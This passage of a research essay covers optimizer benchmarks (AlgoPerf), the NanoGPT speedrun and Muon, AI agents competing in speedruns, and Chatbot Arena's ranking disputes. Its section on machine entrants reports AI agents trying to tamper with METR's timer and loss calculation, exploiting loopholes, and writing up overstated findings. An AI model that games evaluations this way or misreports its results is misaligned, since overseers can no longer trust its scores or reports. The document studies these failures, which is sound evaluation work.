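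The overall ranking was a poor guide for anyone who wanted to train language models. The winning entry missed the target on the language workload, while AdEMAMix, which came twelfth, was one of the two fastest on it. Muon, a matrix-based optimizer like Shampoo, came sixth but would have been first if all the targets had been 12% easier.

Results also depended on the implementation. The improved Schedule-Free AdamW placed first in its PyTorch version and fifth in JAX. Muon scored 0.42 in PyTorch and 0.28 in JAX, mostly because the two versions used different settings.

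Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings of several optimizers on every workload. They scored speed by dividing each workload's time limit by the measured or extrapolated time needed to reach the target, so higher scores are faster. With the best setting for each workload, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one setting for all nine workloads, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99. So Muon is the better choice for a team that can tune it for a particular model, but the self-tuning contest doesn't measure that advantage.

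### Retuning optimizers for language models

Two research groups compared optimizers on language models in 2025, outside a contest. Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until no change clearly helped. They measured each optimizer's speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimizer had used.

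| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Up to about 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | |
| MARS | 2 | under 1.2 | |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 | |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |

The figures for the smaller models are typical values for each type of optimizer. The highest for any optimizer was 1.4, which is close to Shampoo's 1.39 in AlgoPerf, although the models and measures were different. SOAP's inventors were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

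At 1.2 billion parameters, the gain could disappear. Wen and colleagues measured the amount of training text used rather than the time taken, and they estimated that matrix-based optimizers need up to 10% more computation per step with good software. That extra computation could cancel almost all of a saving of about 10% in text. The larger models trained with Muon also did no better than those trained with AdamW on ten language tests, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%.

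*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shows how much this choice of measure matters. It applied AlgoPerf's principles to two small language models and two image models. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. But AdamW was ahead on the language models once the researchers counted time, because the standard Muon code spent over half the training time on the optimizer.

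The claim that the gains shrink as models grow is less certain. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but only when the learning rate and weight decay followed a particular formula as the models grew. Wen and colleagues had predicted the settings for their largest models from those of smaller ones. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, but if Muon's predicted settings were slightly off, its advantage would look too small. Neither study included models as large as the ones companies spend the most on.

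Careful studies also disagree about which optimizer is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models over about 30,000 GPU hours and found AdEMAMix and MARS ahead at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues, who found Muon well ahead of MARS, attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, arguing that MARS benefits from the small batches in the other study. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved with larger ones. Wen and colleagues' other explanation, that they searched learning rates more thoroughly and tuned Muon's separately for different layers, seems more convincing.

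### Did a fair test speed up progress?

So far, AlgoPerf has done more to test claims about training methods than to produce faster ones. Dahl and colleagues hoped it would do for optimizers what ImageNet had done for neural networks, by giving an unpopular method a chance to beat strong competitors. Shampoo, a method from 2018, has come closest to fulfilling that hope. In 2023, the organizers included a version of it among their baselines but singled out NAdamW for doing well on every workload. A year later, Meta's engineers beat NAdamW using their own implementation and settings for Shampoo, so the contest showed more of what the method could do than the organizers' own test had.

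AlgoPerf has also led directly to some improvements. Work on the 2026 entry exposed a flaw in how Schedule-Free AdamW handled batch normalization, a common component of image models, and the algorithm's developers fixed it. The slow speech model led to faster code in JAX.

The clearest change in practice was the adoption of Muon, an optimizer that came from outside AlgoPerf. It was developed in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, developers have since used it for large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. AlgoPerf's first competition had no language-model workload, although a faster optimizer would save the most money on language models. The competition also emphasized methods that work everywhere, so it gave little credit to a method that needs tuning but works well on a single expensive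 job.

Exposing false claims can also speed up research by saving other teams from testing methods that do not work, though nobody has measured how much work this saves. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) used AlgoPerf's workloads to check optimizers that supposedly set their own learning rate. Schedule-Free Adam had reached seven of the eight targets in the competition, and none of the other optimizers tested reached more than five.

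Exposing inflated claims does not require a public contest, since Wen and colleagues did it without a leaderboard. But researchers who retune other people's methods can always be accused of doing it badly, as in the dispute over MARS and Muon. AlgoPerf entrants choose their own settings, so they cannot blame the organizers for a poor choice.

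## The NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model

Muon came from a contest with far fewer rules than AlgoPerf. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan began in 2024, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. They publish their code, and the next entrant usually builds on it. The race started from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. His program took 45 minutes to reproduce the smallest, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By June 2026 the record was about 77 seconds.

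That is a 35-fold speed-up, and none of it came from buying more or newer chips, because the hardware is fixed.

### The rules

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, sets the target as a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is about 10.5 million. A loss of 3.28 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27).

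Entrants may change the model, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the training or test text or the way it is split into tokens. This rule excludes some useful ideas. In January 2025 one contributor finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, with a token vocabulary nearly half the standard size. Jordan found the run interesting but did not count it as a record.

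Results vary randomly between training runs, so a recipe whose average loss is exactly 3.28 would reach the target in about half its runs. Entrants must therefore submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average meets the target. If eight runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013, they have to average about 3.2786 or less.

As in MLPerf, compiling the program does not count toward the time. Entrants took advantage of this with a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of untimed compilation. Jordan banned the setting after the 21st record, which went from 2.93 minutes to 3.00 when it was timed again under the new rules.

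Even identical machines differ slightly in speed, so entrants first rerun the previous record on their own machine. In an example from METR (2026), the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 on the entrant's machine. The new code took 86.22 there, an improvement of 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58. Because each official time is calculated from the previous one, small measurement errors can add up over dozens of records.

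### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

| Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, newer way of encoding word order |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | Several newer design features |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster attention over longer passages |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Many small changes |
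| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | The 77th record |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes from the AI company Recursive |

The 2025 figure comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The latest figure comes from a post by Wang (2026), which gives Recursive's time as 77.34 seconds and the previous record as 79.7 seconds.

Most of the early gain came from training methods that let the model learn more from each token. Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and the 3-minute version needed 0.73 billion. The newer version ran 15 times faster with 13.7 times fewer tokens, so the machine was processing only about 10% more tokens per second. Faster code still mattered because it offset the extra computation that some of the new methods add to each token.

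Most of the methods were not new, however. In April 2026 METR sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up, by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun only 1.6. (The three factors multiply to roughly 31.) One researcher did the sorting by judgment, with help from an AI model. The first 20 records mostly brought an old program up to date, and Muon was the only invention among them. About a third of the later records were inventions, but by then each record saved only a few seconds.

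### Three changes to the model

One of the largest cuts in training time came from a change to attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The old code worked on passages of 1,024 tokens and compared each token with every earlier one in the passage. In November 2024 a contributor switched to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool that skips comparisons the designer has ruled out. The model could then train on passages of about 64,000 tokens without making all the extra comparisons, and training time fell by 30%. For the next record, the attention window started short and widened during training, which cut the time by another 7%.

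The 19th record, set in January 2025, sped up the model's last layer, called the head, which multiplies by a large matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The contributor did this multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 chip has special circuits for. Together with two smaller changes, this cut the training time from 3.4 minutes to 3.14. The gain depends on the chip and on the size of the model. The head's matrix holds about 31% of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2 but only about 5% in the largest, so a company training a large model would save a much smaller share of its training time this way.

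Nine days earlier, another contributor had cut almost 5% by changing one number. The model limited its scores with a formula called a softcap:

limited score = *s* × tanh(score / *s*)

Lowering the softcap *s* from 30 to 15 reduces a score of 30 to about 14.5 instead of 22.9, which stops the model from becoming too confident. Jordan says softcapping is unlikely to work at larger scale because it imposes extra structure on the network.

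### How Muon works

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. Muon updates each matrix as a whole, whereas Adam adjusts each number in it separately.

A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. The update calculated for a matrix during training is also a matrix, and it may be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon makes the update about equally large in every direction, so the model also learns from the directions where it was tiny.

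In simplified form, with *G* as the gradient and *M* as a running sum of past gradients, each step is:

*M* ← *μ* × *M* + *G*

*W* ← *W* − *η* × orth(*M*)

Here *μ* controls how quickly old gradients fade, *η* is the learning rate, and orth(*M*) keeps the directions of *M* but sets every singular value to about 1. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides *M* by its overall size to get *X*, then repeats the following five times:

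*X* ← 3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 (*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

This needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. It replaces each singular value *σ* with 3.4445*σ* − 4.7750*σ*³ + 2.0315*σ*⁵. The table shows how two singular values change, one a hundred times as large as the other.

| Repetition | Large value | Small value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
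| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The values end up between about 0.7 and 1.1 rather than at exactly 1. Jordan found by experiment that this was close enough, and chose the coefficients to raise small values as fast as possible. A more exact version does not seem to help. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect reports that the AI model Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought the values much closer to 1, but the model trained with them had a slightly worse loss.

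Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Two weeks later, another record-setting run split Muon's calculations across the eight chips, which helped bring the time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1.

### From the race to Kimi K2

Within a year, developers were using Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. In the Netflix and ImageNet contests, the winning methods were years old, and the contests led people to adopt them. Muon did not exist before the speedruns, so the speedrun is better evidence that a public race can produce a method as well as spread one.

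Muon also drew on work outside the race. Jordan traces the fast approximation to a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who suggested it as a way to do the calculations in Shampoo. Many of the practical choices came from an earlier speedrun on the CIFAR-10 images. Bernstein and Newhouse might well have arrived at a similar optimizer without either race, though probably later, since inventors can see within half an hour whether a change has worked in a speedrun. The public record also made Muon's improvement easier to believe, because Jordan had already tuned the learning rate of the record it beat, and anyone who thought the older optimizer could do better was free to enter it.

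There is some evidence that the rest of the recipe also works for larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. In the race itself, that version was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's, so much of the gain, but not all of it, remained at the larger size.

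Karpathy has since used many of the speedrun's methods in nanochat, a small open chatbot project. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy puts the cost of beating the largest GPT-2 at about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. The comparison uses 22 varied tests, so the methods improve more than the loss on FineWeb. Cheaper hardware and other research also account for much of the drop in cost.

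Both tests involve models that are tiny by current standards, and researchers still disagree about whether Muon's own advantage shrinks as models grow.

A race on one small model may also miss the best ideas. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new training methods have had larger effects when developers used more computing power. A method that gives a 2% gain at 124 million parameters and a 50% gain at 100 billion would barely improve a speedrun time, while one that gives a 5% gain only on small models would set a record. The length of the run also matters. Q Labs runs Slowrun, a contest for the lowest loss within a time limit, and finds that entrants' approaches vary greatly with the amount of computing allowed.

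### AI agents enter

The speedrun has an unusual advantage for testing whether AI can do AI research, because it documents what people achieved and when. Researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh turned 19 of its records into tasks for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). An AI agent received one record's code, sometimes with hints about the next improvement, and had to match the next record. The models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

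Between late 2025 and early 2026, the official history credited four new records to AI systems, each with a human co-author. METR rates all four as fairly shallow, but one of the systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, May 2026) describes two weeks of work by Claude and Codex agents. The agents entered a separate track that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings and scores entries by the number of training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents depended heavily on ideas that people were posting at the same time. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

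For its larger experiment that August, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and gave 18 models up to about nine days each on an eight-chip machine. The models started at 3,290 steps, while the best public entry had by then reached 2,600.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
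| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones. The better models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. The ranking is less precise than the table suggests, because two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only each model's most promising run. But Fable 5's lead over the next model is several times that difference.

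METR compared the cost of improving the record with people and with AI models. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates for every record, it estimated that all the human work up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, roughly one person's working year. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including computing costs, to improve on the 78th record. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. By METR's measure, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to $3,300, but a person was better value for larger budgets.

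The $3,300 figure depends heavily on the estimate of how much money people needed for each 1%. It would fall to $120 if they needed $1,000 and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and the time spent thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

Agents do much worse when they have to find a method that is new to them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique that trains a model on its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on the technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and their write-ups overstated their findings. Fable 5 had easily beaten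 Sol on the speedrun's optimizer track. One technique is too small a sample to rank the two models, but it shows that a high score on the speedrun does not guarantee original research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also says that agents lack creativity and judgment.

These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved are also getting harder to measure.

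### When the entrants are machines

Jordan's short list of rules suited people who entered for the reputation and would have lost it by cheating, but AI agents look for any way to get a good score. METR had to put the timer and the loss calculation out of the agents' reach after they tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set the best result among the models tested on the CIFAR-10 speedrun but also exploited loopholes.

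Some shortcuts break no rule. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 froze part of the model it was training once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target, and Opus 4.8 kept training past the end of its schedule until the loss reached the target. Both changes save time in the race, but someone who wanted the best possible model would have no target loss to stop at. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, accounting for 50% to 60% of the time saved, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful on other models. Training time alone doesn't show whether an idea would be useful elsewhere, so a race open to AI agents needs people to review the entries, and agents can produce entries much faster than people can read them.

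The number of attempts also weakens the statistical rule. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in one run. If all of them had a true average loss of exactly 3.28, six or seven would pass a 1% test by luck. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the apparent progress of the two oldest models it tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, vanished. Prime Intellect instead required a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand tries, on random seeds the agents could not choose.

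The speedrun works for people because every record is public, but publication also puts the answers into the next models' training data, and more testing cannot fix that. When METR started agents from the 12th record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named some from later records. Starting from the newest record avoids this, but other agents may already have found the improvements that agents are good at finding, which would make the next model look weak. An organizer who wants to compare models therefore has to keep some improvements secret, as Epoch AI did in effect by choosing a paper too recent to be in the models' training data. Publishing everything still works if the goal is faster training code.

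## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes

Chatbot Arena has no stored answers that could leak into a model's training data. A visitor to its website types whatever they like, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023, when multiple-choice exams no longer reflected what people used chatbots for. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to its operator, LMArena (2025).

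### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength *s* and calculates the chance of winning from two strengths:

P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), where *s* = 10^(rating/400)

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings and only sets the scale. If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A is 10^(100/400) ≈ 1.78 times as strong as B, so it should win 1.78/2.78 ≈ 64% of their contests.

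Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that users have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Adding 50 points to every rating would not change these predictions.

The leading models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. Under the rating formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

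Measuring gaps that small takes many votes. Suppose a model faces equally good opponents whose ratings are already known. After *n* votes, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√*n*, and near 50% each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. LMArena normally considers a new model's rank settled after 3,000 votes, when the standard error of its rating is about 6 points. Chance alone can therefore move a model a couple of places.

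### What a rank is worth

Hays and colleagues point out that consumers, investors and technology companies treat Arena rankings as credible evidence of quality. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that the winners of such contests gain recognition, downloads, citations and the trust of the public and institutions. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google took it back the next day with another version of Gemini.

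The Berkeley project became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, describes Arena's product as a way for organizations to judge how models perform in practical use. Arena also tests unreleased models for the businesses whose models it ranks and, on request, gives those businesses data from their models' contests to help them improve the models.

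### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this cooperation had biased the ranking toward a few large companies. They combined records of 2 million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors.

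The Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the results they wanted. To find these models, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, plus another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They also found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

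The large companies also received most of the data. OpenAI's models accounted for an estimated 20.4% of it and Google's for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) together accounted for 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka, a startup. Developers that served their own models could see every question those models received, while developers that relied on another company's servers could typically request only 20% of the data on their models.

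These questions are useful for training because some of them come up again. Of the questions users asked in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

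| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

By the rating formula, raising a model's win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% adds about 200 points. MMLU doesn't test how well a model explains something or follows instructions, and those abilities may have improved for users elsewhere too. Singh and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gain was specific to the Arena. The experiment does show that a company with more Arena data can raise its model's score on a test built from Arena questions without adding to the model's knowledge.

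### The best of several equal variants

Publishing the highest-scoring of several equally good variants inflates a score, just as reporting the best of several training runs does. Suppose a company tests *N* variants, each with a true rating of 1,200 and 3,000 votes. The measured ratings scatter around 1,200 with a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the company publishes the highest.

| Variants tested | Average published rating |
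|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,210 |
| 27 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 1,214 |

With 27 variants, the company gains about 13 points, or roughly four places among the leading models. Statisticians call this kind of exaggeration the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that halving the exaggeration in a benchmark's top score takes about four times as many test tasks. Halving it on Chatbot Arena likewise takes about four times as many votes.

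Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the 17-point difference, but the published ranks would still have differed. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The paper's simulations produced much larger gains, given as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 30 points, the best would score about 61 points above their average, but luck would account for less than 3 of those points. The rest would come from Arena voters' real preference for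 that variant. A company that tested variants this way would be using voters to choose its product, not faking its score, but a rival limited to one entry could not do the same.

Hays and colleagues proved that a company can also gain this advantage publicly, by entering several copies of a model, since each copy is another chance at a lucky score. They propose making companies rank their own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 does better in the votes, it keeps its score, and if copy 2 does better, it drops to copy 1's score. Either way, the company's best score is copy 1's, so it gains nothing by entering copy 2.

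A model's rank also depends on which opponents it faces. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated adding ten copies of whichever model would help a given competitor most. This typically raised the competitor by 1 to 7 places, and in one case from 19th to 4th. Extra opponents can shift ranks systematically because a single number doesn't fully describe a model's strength. A model may do better against one rival than its rating predicts and worse against another.

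### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had placed just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Arena, but the version that earned this rank was different from the one Meta released. Meta described the entry in its own materials as an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality", according to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Researchers who compared the two versions found that the Arena one used more emojis and gave longer, more polished answers.

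Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft report that, according to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is a clear example of Goodhart's law, and it didn't depend on statistical luck. Meta gave voters a model they liked and gave developers a different one. The votes may have been accurate for the first model, but developers could learn little from them about the second.

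### The operator's reply and the new rules

Arena rejected much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said the 100-point figure came from arbitrary assumptions and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrived. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena was roughly right about the effect of luck alone. Arena also objected that the fine-tuning experiment used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions instead of human votes. This objection is fair, and it limits what the experiment can prove about Arena ratings.

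Other parts of the dispute were smaller than they appeared. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, not 8.8%. The smaller figure, which Singh and colleagues gave as 8.9% in their paper, covered only fully open-source models. Adding their separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But a policy open to every developer helps only those that know about it and have many variants to test.

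LMArena updated its rules in May 2025 to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and it promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the site had effectively stopped showing to users, but it officially listed only 47 as retired. From July 2025 it also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking so that outsiders could recalculate it.

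When a company has tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the bonus that came from luck but do not remove it. If 3,000 test votes still count alongside 2,000 new ones, a 13-point bonus falls to about 8. A company that tests exactly 10 variants avoids the label and still gets an average bonus of 10 points.

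LMArena did not ban withdrawing scores or set a fixed limit on variants, the two recommendations that would have changed private testing most. Under its rules, it also still shows users the ten leading models more often than most older ones, which it says gives visitors a better experience. The companies that make the leading models therefore continue to collect more data.

### Why developers might copy one another

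In 2026 several groups used game theory to study how leaderboards affect what companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among skills such as coding and writing. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, with each skill weighted by its importance in the evaluation, minus the cost of the investment. Developers also differ in how much skill they gain from the same investment.

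When developers are equally good at turning money into each skill, the game has a stable outcome in which they all build the same model, because they face the same weights and costs and so have the same best plan. When their strengths differ enough, they specialize. In one of the paper's examples, two developers are each four times as effective at one skill as at the other. Each invests only in its stronger skill, and neither can gain by switching.

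Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. In another example, two developers invest in different things, but their models end up with nearly identical skills because both investments mainly improve the skill that counts for more.

Raman and colleagues then examined Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. In each of eight question categories, they subtracted the developer's overall strength and the category's general difficulty to isolate the developer's relative strengths. On average, these were about as similar between developers as random shuffling would make them. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently strong in creative writing.

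Developers also improved most where they were weak, perhaps because they worked on those weaknesses. If a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in one category than in another, its next main model typically gained 4.8 points more in the first category. The estimate barely changed when the researchers corrected for luck, which could explain some of the pattern because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

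Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the 50th shrank by 66%. Specialization grew at first and then declined, so the persistent differences between developers may not be permanent.

Raman and colleagues compared the ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the tokens. To measure how widely customers spread their use, they calculated the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the developers' squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as barely more than one. The effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

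If leaderboards were making all models alike, customers would have less reason to use models from several developers, although price differences could also lead them to do so. The data cover only one service, and some of its traffic comes from software that chooses a model automatically. Raman and colleagues say their results do not establish that evaluation caused any of these patterns.

### Competing for rank

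Raman and colleagues assume that a slightly better model earns a slightly higher payoff. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) instead assumes that developers are rewarded for their rank, so passing the next competitor brings a sudden increase in reward. The paper studies post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a pretrained model, and assumes that they can devote some of it to the benchmark's type of task without making the model better in general.

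If passing the next competitor costs less than the reward, companies never stop tuning their models to overtake each other. Suppose moving from second to first is worth $1 million and costs $100,000 in extra tuning. The second company will pay for it, and the former leader then has the same reason to respond. If every move costs more than it earns, nobody tunes for the test and the ranking is correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual danger is an endless race rather than a stable but wrong ranking.

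Their solution is for the organizer to train every model on the same task before testing it. They tried this with five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Without the shared training, one model needed only 18 extra training steps to overtake another. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have needed 384,668. The second number is imprecise because it comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the experiment, but a large increase is plausible because each model had already learned most of what it could from training on the task.

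This would be hard to do on the Arena. The organizer would need permission to train each company's model, and the Arena has no single task to train it on. Chen and colleagues' theory still fits the top of the Arena, where scores are so close that gaining a few points through tuning can move a model up several ranks.

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines how the votes are added up. People can use one model for coding and another for writing, though they sometimes choose badly. A win counts the same whether the winner is slightly or far better, so a strong new model gains more wins by being a little better at everything than by being far better at one thing.

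In one of their examples, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a newcomer has 12 points of quality to divide between the tasks. The table extends their example to the quality users receive.

| Newcomer's quality on the two tasks | Average win rate | Average weighted win rate | Average quality users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

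Win rate favors the all-rounder, although users would be better off with the specialist. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose the weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the quality of its answer. To use it, the Arena would also have to ask voters to score the winning answer, and people score answers less reliably than they choose between two. The example also assumes that a company can freely trade quality on one task for quality on another, but a real company could not double its model's coding ability by giving up on history. Raman and colleagues' data show no general move toward identical all-rounders.

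### Faster progress or different progress

The Arena changed what some companies worked on. Meta built a version of its model for the Arena's voters, and companies tested dozens of variants on them. The Arena probably influenced post-training most, where a developer can quickly change the tone, length and formatting of a model's answers. The Arena also favored the tastes of people who enjoy testing chatbots. Singh and colleagues note that in one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The Decoder cites a user who found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work while it ranked much lower on the Arena.

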